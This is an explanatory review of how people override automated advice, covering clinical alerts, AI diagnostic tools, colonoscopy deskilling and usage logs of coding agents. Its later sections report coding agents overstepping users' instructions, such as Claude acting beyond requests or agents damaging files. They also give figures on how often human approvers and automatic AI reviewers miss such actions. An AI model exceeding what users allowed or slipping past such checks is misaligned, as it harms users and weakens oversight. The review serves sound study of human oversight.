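Repeated warnings can raise the override rate even if a doctor's judgement stays the same. Suppose a doctor sees an allergy warning for each of 100 patients, changes the drug for 20 of them and overrides the other 80 warnings, a rate of 80%. The doctor then renews those 80 prescriptions every month for 11 months, overriding the same warning each time. By the end of the year, the log contains 980 warnings and 960 overrides, a rate of 98%, although the doctor has made only 100 real decisions. The allergy records from 2023 may partly reflect this effect, since they contain an average of 11 warnings per patient.

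Time alone had little visible effect on acceptance of six new reminders that Ancker and colleagues tracked. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one of them, a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65. Many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. For two others, acceptance rose slowly for six months and then declined slowly. The remaining three showed no clear pattern.

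Doctors do seem to respond less to some alerts over time. Ancker and colleagues cite a study of alerts asking doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial, which found that the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. They also cite a hospital that removed irrelevant warnings, after which its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. That rate could have fallen without any change in the pharmacists' behaviour, because the hospital had removed warnings they would have overridden.

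Timing may matter too. A participant interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) described opening a patient's chart with a specific goal and not wanting to deal with an unrelated prompt then. The reminders in the primary care study usually appeared when a clinician opened the chart.

### Few records of AI predictions

*Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* (Waldock, Guni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies of AI tools that make medical predictions. Only four reported how often clinicians overrode the AI, with rates from 12% to 38%. That count is uncertain because another passage of the review gives it as one. About three-quarters of the 50 studies tested the AI on old patient data, so no clinician could override it.

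These rates are well below those for drug warnings. A drug warning appears only when the system flags a problem with a doctor's decision, while an AI prediction may match what the doctor already thinks. Counting such agreements lowers the override rate considerably, as the ear-disease experiment showed, so the lower rates don't mean that clinicians trust AI more than fixed rules.

A much larger change appears in Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics*, which reports that a confidence-scoring scheme reduced overrides from 87.64% to 33.29%. The paper describes this as a reduction in clinicians' overrides, but no clinician took part. The researchers gave a language model, Qwen 2.5, the records of 6,689 heart and circulation cases from a Boston hospital, all from 2001 to 2012. The model produced a diagnosis for each case, stated its confidence,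 and rated how clearly it could explain its reasoning. A formula then decided whether to count the diagnosis as overridden:

score = w₁ × confidence + w₂ × similarity + w₃ × length

Similarity is how closely the model's diagnosis matches the one in the hospital's records. Length is 1 for a diagnosis of 30 to 100 characters and 0.7 for any other. The weights and the pass mark depend on how the model rates its own explanation. If it rates the explanation as moderately clear, the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a score below 0.65 counts as an override.

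Suppose a diagnosis has a confidence value of 0.75, a similarity of 0.4 and a length value of 1. Its score is 0.45 + 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.67, so it counts as accepted. If the researchers raised the pass mark to 0.70, the same diagnosis would count as an override. The original 87.64% came from earlier versions of the scheme, before the researchers adjusted its settings, so the drop mainly reflects changes to their own rule.

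The other results have the same problem. The formula rejected 99.3% of diagnoses with a stated confidence of 70–79% and only 1.7% of those at 90–99%, but it gives confidence a large weight, so this pattern is partly built in. The scheme also needs a recorded diagnosis for comparison, which a doctor with a new patient wouldn't yet have. Yu and colleagues plan to compare the scheme with physicians' decisions, but until they do, the figures are not evidence of how doctors respond to confidence scores. The experiment with explanations fitted to doctors' trust is more informative on that question because real doctors made the decisions, although the patients were fictional.

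### AI Consult in Nairobi

AI Consult checks clinicians' notes at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes how a clinical officer named Njeri heard an unusual sound in an infant's heart. Njeri would normally have sent the child home but credits the tool with prompting a referral to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

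*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the tool in 15 clinics from late January to mid-April 2025, over almost 40,000 visits. Penda randomly chose about half of the clinicians in each clinic to use it. A language model, GPT-4o, reviewed each part of the notes, such as the diagnosis or prescription, as the clinician completed it. The tool showed a green tick for no concerns, a yellow bell for moderate concerns, and a red pop-up warning for serious ones. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red warning before continuing, but they could leave their decision unchanged.

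The researchers measured the share of visits that ended with a red warning still unresolved. This is close to an override rate, but the denominator is all visits rather than all warnings. The tool also ran invisibly for the clinicians in the comparison group, which showed how often their notes would have triggered a warning.

| Share of visits | Clinicians with the tool | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
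| Unresolved red warning at the end, early in the study | 35–40% | 35–40% |
| Unresolved red warning at the end, later in the study | 20% | 40% |
| Red warning on the first check, early in the study | 45% | 45–50% |
| Red warning on the first check, later in the study | 35% | 45–50% |

At first, seeing the warnings made almost no difference. Penda's staff reviewed the red warnings, found most were of good quality, and tried to find out why clinicians weren't acting on them.

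Part of the problem was that the tool had become slow as more clinicians used it, so its advice often came too late. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds, and the team rewrote the model's instructions so it stopped recommending tests the clinics didn't have. Some clinicians had also been writing their notes after the patient had left for the pharmacy, so Penda coached them to write during the visit.

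From March, the team also tried to persuade clinicians to act on the warnings. Respected colleagues at each clinic gave weekly coaching, and training sessions covered real cases in which a warning had improved a patient's care. Penda told each clinician how many of their visits ended in red and how they ranked against their peers, and many were surprised by their rank.

All these changes came within a few weeks, so the study can't separate their effects from one another or from the effect of experience. No group had the tool without the coaching. Results from the first month suggest that a little experience alone doesn't do much, but a month is short, and the tool was slow for part of it. The ranking may also have changed what Penda's clinicians wanted, since they looked better if they resolved the AI's warnings. Almog's freelancers, by contrast, overrode an AI more when an evaluator could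 see how often they had followed it.

Unresolved warnings fell for two reasons. By the end, clinicians with the tool triggered fewer red warnings, apparently because they had learned what caused them, and they resolved a larger share of the ones they did trigger. If they had resolved warnings only as often as the comparison group did without prompting, about 28–31% of their visits would have ended with a red warning, rather than the actual 20%. Avoiding warnings therefore accounts for roughly half of the 20-point gap between the groups, and responding to them accounts for the other half. This is an approximation, because a visit that starts without a red warning can still end with one.

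Independent physicians read a sample of the notes without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found that many unresolved warnings had pointed to real problems. They saw a treatment error in 68% of visits where the tool's final rating of the treatment was red, compared with 34% where it was green. From March onwards, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than the comparison group. In the first month, the reductions were 6% and 4%, too small to distinguish from chance.

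This is better evidence than a falling override rate alone, because physicians checked the decisions. But they judged only what clinicians had written, and a clinician who wrote fuller notes to satisfy the tool might have looked more careful without treating the patient differently. Two physicians who read the same notes often disagreed about whether the notes contained an error. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

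Clinicians also varied widely around this average. The tenth with the fewest unresolved warnings left at most 20% of their visits in red at the start and none at the end. The tenth with the most unresolved warnings improved for a while and then slipped back, and Korom and colleagues suspect they lost interest in the tool. A rate of zero isn't necessarily ideal, since a clinician who follows every warning will also follow the wrong ones.

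A separate trial later in 2025 included 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. Experts judged more than 90% of 1,000 serious warnings to be safe and appropriate, according to a summary by the medical information service epocrates. This suggests that most of the early overrides at Penda were mistaken. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because so few treatments failed, useful warnings had few chances to prevent a failure, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

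### Skill without the AI

Clinicians can override an AI correctly only if they can recognize its mistakes, and using the AI regularly might weaken that ability. Researchers have studied this in colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. An AI can draw a box around anything on the screen that looks like a polyp, but the doctor has to find any polyps it misses.

Suppose the AI misses 100 polyps in a year and the doctor spots 70 of them. If the doctor's unaided skill falls by a fifth, the doctor will spot only 56. The 14 additional missed polyps won't appear in any log of overrides, because neither the AI nor the doctor noticed them.

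A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) describes, found a decline of about this size. It covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres and used only colonoscopies performed without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648 procedures, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The result surprised Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, who suspected that over-reliance on AI partly caused it (Rogelberg, *Fortune*, 2025).

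Once the centres had the AI, they randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it, according to The Hospitalist, so doctors couldn't have saved the AI for their most difficult patients. But the main comparison, between the periods before and after the AI arrived, wasn't randomized.

Other things changed between those periods. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have been more tired or had less time for each patient. Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits. Allan Tucker, another AI researcher, notes that the department went through major changes during the study.

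Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such decline in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
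|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly better or worse after losing the AI than before getting it. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The phases also lasted many months, so the less experienced doctors may have gained enough skill through ordinary practice to offset any loss.

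Some evidence suggests that AI can help people learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those who trained without it, though the study included only six doctors. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced.

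The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it for some of their patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. Such a loss would still matter in a hospital that uses AI every day, where doctors need to catch its errors while relying on it.

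## Usage logs of coding agents

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read files, edit them and run commands on a programmer's computer. The programmer makes a request, such as fixing a broken login page. The agent then takes an action, gets the result and chooses the next action, repeating this until it finishes or has a question. Everything from the request to the agent's reply is one turn. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, takes about ten actions per request on average, and a typical session has about four turns, according to the company's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026).

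### Three ways to override a coding agent

Programmers can override an agent by refusing a permission prompt for a single action, such as running a command that deletes a folder, or by rejecting its plan for a whole task before it changes anything. They can also interrupt the agent while it is running.

The denominator depends on the kind of override and can be the number of prompts shown, plans presented or turns. Programmers can let the agent take every action without asking, which Anthropic calls full auto-approval. The refusal rate then excludes them, because they have no prompts to refuse.

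The categories overlap in practice. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. Presenting a plan made up 0.1% of the agents' actions, but it was the last action before 14.7% of interruptions. Many of those interruptions were probably rejected plans.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

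Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people's use of Claude Code changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full auto-approval in about 20% of their sessions, and this share rose gradually to over 40% by 750 sessions. But more experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

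Auto-approval and interruptions can both rise because auto-approval changes when a user can object. Suppose an agent is asked to correct a spelling mistake on a web page but also tries to reorganize the database. A user who approves every action can refuse the first database command. A user who has turned on auto-approval will notice only once the agent is already changing the database, and has to interrupt it. Both users object to the same thing, but the log records a refused prompt for the first and an interruption for the second.

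This shift is probably not the whole explanation. Suppose a user's interruption rate depended only on whether auto-approval was on, and all sessions had the same number of turns. To match Anthropic's figures, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns with auto-approval and only 1% without it:

20% × 21% + 80% × 1% = 5%

40% × 21% + 60% × 1% = 9%

A 21-fold difference seems too large. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input, or may have learned when to step in.

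Users sometimes interrupt an agent that is doing nothing wrong. Anthropic had its model Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the user had received enough help to continue alone, and in another 7%, the user wanted to take the next step themselves.

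### Did users come to trust the agent?

Anthropic thinks the gradual rise in auto-approval suggests that users steadily gained trust in the agent. That would fit the learning model, in which users stop overriding the AI as they see more of its successes. But changes in the product, the model's quality, users' habits or which users remain could produce a similar rise.

At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic acknowledges that some users may have wanted auto-approval from the start but taken a while to find it. This could explain an early rise in its use, but it's a less convincing explanation for a rise that continued over hundreds of sessions.

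Users who leave are a more serious problem for the comparison. The data covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026, so reaching 750 sessions would have taken an average of about five a day. Such heavy users may already have differed from the average newcomer when they started.

For example, suppose 20 of 100 new users always choose auto-approval and the other 80 never do. If all 20 stay but only 30 of the 80 do, the share using auto-approval doubles to 40%, even though nobody has changed their behaviour. Anthropic's June study gives some reason to suspect a pattern like this. When a session ran into trouble, users who seemed to be novices at the task abandoned it 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Novices also had Claude do less per request, about five actions compared with 12 for experts. If people who give up on sessions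 also tend to give up on the product, the remaining users will delegate more on average.

Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions per session among Anthropic's staff fell by 39%, from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The most obvious explanation other than growing trust is that the models improved. An agent that succeeds more often needs less correction, so interventions could have fallen this much even if the staff trusted it no more than before.

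The two staff figures also cover different work. The success rate is for the most difficult of four task categories, as judged by Claude, while the intervention figure is an average over all sessions. The staff figures are consistent with the rise in customers' interruptions, because interventions per session can fall when a task takes fewer turns, even if people intervene just as often per turn.

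Anthropic argues that better models can't be the only cause of growing autonomy, because the longest turns grew without sharp jumps when new models came out. The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The argument is weaker than it looks, because people need time to discover what a new model can do and a seven-day average smooths out jumps. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled by mid-February.

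Logs from outside the company show no general fall in overrides as models improved. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, Claude Code users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back after about 46% of turns, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. These rates were fairly stable from January to September 2026, even though people delegated much more of the writing. Over roughly the same period, the share of sessions in which agents wrote more than 99% of the final code rose from under 20% to over 50%.

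The override rate could stay level as agents improve if people give better agents harder work. Anthropic estimated that the value of the average Claude Code task rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026, based on what similar jobs would cost on a freelance marketplace. Harder tasks could then offset the drop in errors on any given task.

The 46% is approximate. A small language model identified the pushback, and it agreed with human judges on 79% of 100 test prompts. The programmers were early adopters of a new logging tool, and about 16% of the sessions were spent working on the tool's own code. The logs also leave out sessions in which people abandoned all the agent's work, so they probably miss some of the strongest objections.

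### Trust or habit?

An approval log doesn't show whether someone trusted the agent or clicked without reading, but surveys suggest that both are common. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handled permission requests. Of these, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. But 57.0% said they were more likely to grant permission to a tool or vendor they trusted from experience or reputation. One practitioner they interviewed complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

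People may save their attention for what seems important. In the same survey, 76.6% said they took more care over requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 69.2% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary. These figures are all self-reported, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share who have become less careful is probably higher than a third.

Checking the finished code doesn't seem to explain why programmers ignore the prompts. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, which was not a significant difference. Checking the code catches many mistakes, but it won't reveal that the agent read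 a password or deleted a customer's data along the way. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, so they didn't seem to compensate by checking prompts more carefully.

Code review records show change over time more directly. On the code-sharing site GitHub, agents can submit a proposed change, or pull request, for a person to approve before it becomes part of a project. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in 2025, for a total of 11,429 reviews. The table compares the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews.

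| Outcome of the review | Earlier half | Later half |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |

The same people appear in both columns, so the rise can't be due to users leaving. A general loss of rigour also seems unlikely to explain it, since approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. The agents' pull requests did not become smaller either.

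Reviewers' comments on specific lines of code also fell, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last. Yu and colleagues see this as a sign of habit, because someone who had rationally come to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as closely. That inference is doubtful, because better code gives reviewers less to comment on and a rational reviewer would spend less time checking an agent with a good record.

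Yu and colleagues also modelled each reviewer's approvals using experience and the date. Experience predicted approval and the date hardly did, which suggests that better agents weren't the main cause of the rise in approvals. However, reviewers gain experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate. The study didn't measure the code's quality, so it's unclear how much of the rise was a mistake.

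### Why people approve commands but reject plans

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported that users approved 93% of prompts. The refusal rate for prompts thus fell from 7% to 3% between the two posts, though the mix of prompts and users may have changed.

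The gap between prompts and plans could arise even if people read both equally carefully, because a plan combines many choices and one bad choice is enough to reject it. If a plan contained 16 independent choices and the user found each one acceptable 97% of the time, the user would accept the whole plan 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶), which is the rate Anthropic observed.

Plans also involve more of the decisions that people want to make themselves. In Anthropic's June study, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, the most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than the developer had asked for (51%). Only 34% cited a risky or destructive command. A user who rejects a plan often has information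 the agent lacks, such as which features a customer wants.

Permission prompts can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which the user had turned on automatic approval and 31 in which the prompt was uninformative. For example, an agent may ask to run a script that has an ordinary name but harmful contents. The user would have to open the script to find out, and few people will do that dozens of times a day. The reports cover only cases in which something went wrong, so they don't show how risky automatic approval is in general.

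The 97% figure covers only the permission prompts that users still received, and many users have chosen to receive fewer. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without asking, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

Turning off permission prompts can reduce the total number of overrides even if users interrupt more often. Suppose a turn includes five prompts and the user refuses 3% of them, independently of one another. The user then refuses at least one prompt in about 14% of turns. Auto-approval removes all those refusals, while the rise in interruptions that Anthropic found adds only about 4 percentage points.

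### What a careful reviewer would approve

Most commands are harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. An approval rate of 97% is therefore weak evidence for Anthropic's suggestion that many users are clicking by reflex. Automatic reviewers provide a useful comparison because they read every request they receive.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area in which it can act without asking. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate AI that reviews the agent's requests to act outside the sandbox. In an illustration based on use within OpenAI, the agent would have stopped to ask the user for approval on 720 of 10,000 actions. The reviewer approved 713 of these and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue,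 so it had to stop and ask the user only three times.

Cursor, another developer of coding tools, has a similar system. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and that about 7% of chats include at least one interruption.

| Reviewer | What it reviews | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code users | Permission prompts | 97% |
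| Codex's automatic reviewer | Actions outside the sandbox | 99% |
| Cursor's automatic reviewer | Actions that existing rules and the sandbox don't cover | About 96% |

The three reviewers see different actions, so the small differences between them mean little. The Codex reviewer also refused about 90% of the test cases in which an agent had overstepped the user's instructions, so a reviewer can approve 99% of everyday requests and still catch most of the dangerous ones. To find out whether people do the same, researchers need to test them on requests known to be dangerous.

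### The planted command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study, and they worked with Claude Code in an environment set up for the experiment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

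Of 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. An automatic check that Anthropic had developed to replace the approval prompts blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The published counts also show how many commands were both refused by testers and blocked by the check.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
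| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both the check and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers therefore provided very little protection against the check's mistakes, catching about 5% of the 116 commands it missed.

About 17% of testers refused the command early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like automation bias growing with repetition, the counterpart of alert fatigue among clinicians, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Unless the command's timing was randomized, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start. The decline also happened within a single session, so it doesn't show how months of experience would affect refusals.

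The testers weren't working on their own code, which probably made them less careful. A dangerous command could not destroy anything they cared about, and they may have assumed that the study's environment was safe. The true figure for programmers at work could therefore be considerably higher than 13.6%. On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Fatigue seems to have been only part of the problem, since about 83% of testers approved the command even early in the sessions.

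People can block bad requests more reliably when those requests are common and easy to understand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, purchases and similar tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. The published figures imply that people who reviewed each action separately blocked roughly 60% of these seven actions.

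Another group first set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but the share of overreach they blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower. They had mostly chosen to have the agent ask each time, and then approved the requests. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, a person had approved 133. So fewer prompts don't guarantee more careful decisions. The tasks were very different from programming, and 39% of the requests were bad, so the 60% figure is weak evidence of how many dangerous commands a programmer would catch among hundreds of harmless ones.

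### Replacing the prompts

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user had already chosen another setting. Enterprise customers still had to turn it on. In late October, the company announced it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps.

Claude Code can read files and edit those within the project without the check, while most other actions, such as running commands, go to a separate model. That model receives the user's messages and the proposed action, but not Claude's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. If it blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

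The check performed worse in Anthropic's earlier tests than in the experiment with testers. On 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff, it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones. But it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Some of the 52 were in the test because an employee had refused them, so at least some people were reading their prompts. Anthropic wrote that the check was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviewed every action, and that it should not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

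In August, Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. A model classified 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval as containing a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users chose their own mode, and they may keep manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic recommends for important changes to live systems. Such work would produce more serious harm under either mode.

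All of these comparisons come from a company that is studying its own product and has an interest in agents that can run for hours without stopping. Other developers have also moved toward agents that stop less often. Cursor has made its automatic reviewer the default for new users, and Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex sessions with automatic review stop for human approval about 200 times less often than those with manual approval.

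These changes will also alter what the logs measure. A second AI now handles much of the routine approval that the logs used to record as users' decisions, so a fall in human overrides after August 2026 would not necessarily mean that users' trust had changed. The refusal rate could even rise as routine requests stop reaching people.

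## Trial designs that separate the user's change from the AI's

Four changes can each affect how often users override Claude Code. Anthropic released better models, users gained experience, some users left, and people gave the agent harder tasks. A before-and-after comparison shows only their combined effect.

Changes in the cases are easy to overlook. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* tested models that predict kidney injury, delirium and sepsis on several years of records from two hospitals. At one hospital, the alert rate gradually rose and false alarms became more common, although the conditions themselves did not become more common and the models ranked patients by risk about as well as before. The likely cause of the rise was that patients' records contained more and more observations. Doctors using these models would have had good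 reason to override more alerts each year, even if neither they nor the models had changed.

Statistical adjustment may not separate the user's change from the AI's. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe how Google measured whether people learn to ignore search advertisements. They found it "basically impossible" to adjust for seasons and software updates, because even small changes in these could hide the learning, but they succeeded with a better experiment.

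### Four effects of an AI adviser

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) designs such experiments for AI advice. In its setting, people make a series of two-option decisions, such as whether each patient needs treatment, with an AI that never changes. A decision may depend on how often the person has seen the AI's advice before, so the paper defines four effects by comparing different exposure histories at the same time, *t*.

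Suppose people are right 70% of the time if they have never had the AI, 75% if they are using it for the first time, 71% if they have always had it, and 68% if they have just lost it.

| Effect | Symbol | Comparison at time *t* | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | τ | Always had the AI, minus never had it | +1 point |
| Immediate | δ | Has the AI for the first time, minus never had it | +5 points |
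| Habituation | Δ | Always had the AI, minus has it for the first time | −4 points |
| Skilling | λ | Had the AI until now, minus never had it | −2 points |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, because the result for first-time users cancels out. If Y is the share of right decisions:

τ = Y(always) − Y(never) = [Y(first time) − Y(never)] + [Y(always) − Y(first time)] = δ + Δ

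This AI helps newcomers a good deal, but most of the benefit disappears with use. A trial that reported only the 1-point average would make it look almost useless. Refresher training might restore the benefit, or the AI could give advice only in cases where people need it. An AI that helped everyone by 1 point from the first day would have the same global effect, but refresher training would not improve its effect. If the signs were reversed, with −4 for first use and +5 for habituation, users would need to practise before working on real cases.

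These figures don't show why the benefit fades. Users may have started accepting everything, or ignoring everything. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out, but another of their measures would also help. They call a decision "yielding" if the person would have gone against the recommendation without seeing it, but follows it when it is on the screen. Provided that seeing a recommendation never drives anyone away from it:

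effect = share of decisions in which people yield × average gain when they yield

Switching to the AI's recommendation corrects an error if the recommendation is right and creates one if it is wrong. If 75% of switches follow right recommendations, accuracy on those decisions rises by 75 − 25 = 50 percentage points on average.

| Users | Decisions in which they yield | Of these, recommendation right | Effect |
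|---|---|---|---|
| First-time users | 10% | 75% | +5 points |
| Long-term users who accept too much | 20% | 52.5% | +1 point |
| Long-term users who ignore the AI | 2% | 75% | +1 point |

Both kinds of long-term user have a habituation effect of −4 points, but one overrides the AI less often than newcomers do and the other more often. Researchers can estimate how often people yield to the AI by also recording recommendations that people don't see. They then subtract the rate of agreement with these hidden recommendations from the rate of agreement with visible ones.

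Newcomers also help to separate habituation from changes in the cases. The change in the global effect since the start of a trial has two parts:

τ at time *t* − τ at the start = (δ at time *t* − δ at the start) + Δ at time *t*

Suppose the global effect was +5 points in January and +1 in June. If people who first use the AI in June still gain 5 points, repeated use caused the decline. If they gain only 1 point, something else caused it. Perhaps the patients were different, or users had become better at the job itself.

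A negative skilling effect means that people who lose the AI do worse than if they had never had it. The fall in detection at the Polish colonoscopy centres may be an example, though that study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI.

### The stepped double wedge design

A trial can estimate all four effects only if it includes people with each of the four histories at the same time. Wang and Baiocchi's stepped double wedge design does this by giving the AI to some people and withdrawing it from others, both at staggered dates. A trial with three periods has six groups. The last column applies Wang and Baiocchi's formula for dividing up the participants, which minimizes the worst-case total error.

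| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | – | – | 22% |
| Always | AI | AI | AI | 19% |
| Starts in period 2 | – | AI | AI | 16% |
| Starts in period 3 | – | – | AI | 18% |
| Stops after period 1 | AI | – | – | 11% |
| Stops after period 2 | AI | AI | – | 13% |

The researchers randomly assign each person to a group. They run the AI on every case, but hide its output from people who don't have access in a given period. They compare the groups within each period, so a month of unusually difficult cases affects every group.

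In period 3, the global effect is the "always" group's result minus the "never" group's. The immediate effect is the result for people who have just started minus the "never" group's, and the habituation effect is the "always" group's result minus that of people who have just started. The skilling effect is the result for people who have just stopped minus the "never" group's. In period 2, people due to start in period 3 still count as "never", and those due to stop after period 2 still count as "always".

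The "never" group is the largest because three of the four comparisons use it. The design needs many participants because only about 41% contribute to the estimate of the global effect in period 3. In a simpler trial that gave half the participants the AI throughout, every participant would contribute. Wang and Baiocchi suggest the simpler trial when participants are scarce.

The design also assumes that participants don't influence one another. At Penda, clinicians with and without AI Consult worked in the same clinics and could have discussed its warnings. Assigning whole clinics to a schedule would reduce this problem but require many clinics.

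The double wedge extends a design that staggers only the starting dates, from *Minimax designs for causal effects in temporal experiments with treatment habituation* (Basse, Ding and Toulis, 2019). One of the paper's examples is a promotional campaign in which people gradually learn to ignore repeated mailings.

### Why randomizing each case gives biased answers

Some trials randomize, for each case, whether the user sees the AI's advice. In one such trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge saw a risk score only for even-numbered cases. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that a judge in this position might ignore the score completely to treat all defendants consistently. The same judge might use the score if it came with every case.

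More generally, advice on one case can change how a person handles the next. Someone who sees advice in half the cases has only half the exposure of an ordinary user, so the trial measures a half-formed habit. Wang and Baiocchi calculate the resulting error for three simple habits:

- With growing automation bias, people agree with the AI more after each exposure, whether it is right or wrong.
- With growing alert fatigue, they agree less after each wrong recommendation they see.
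- With gradual learning, they agree more when the AI is right and less when it is wrong.

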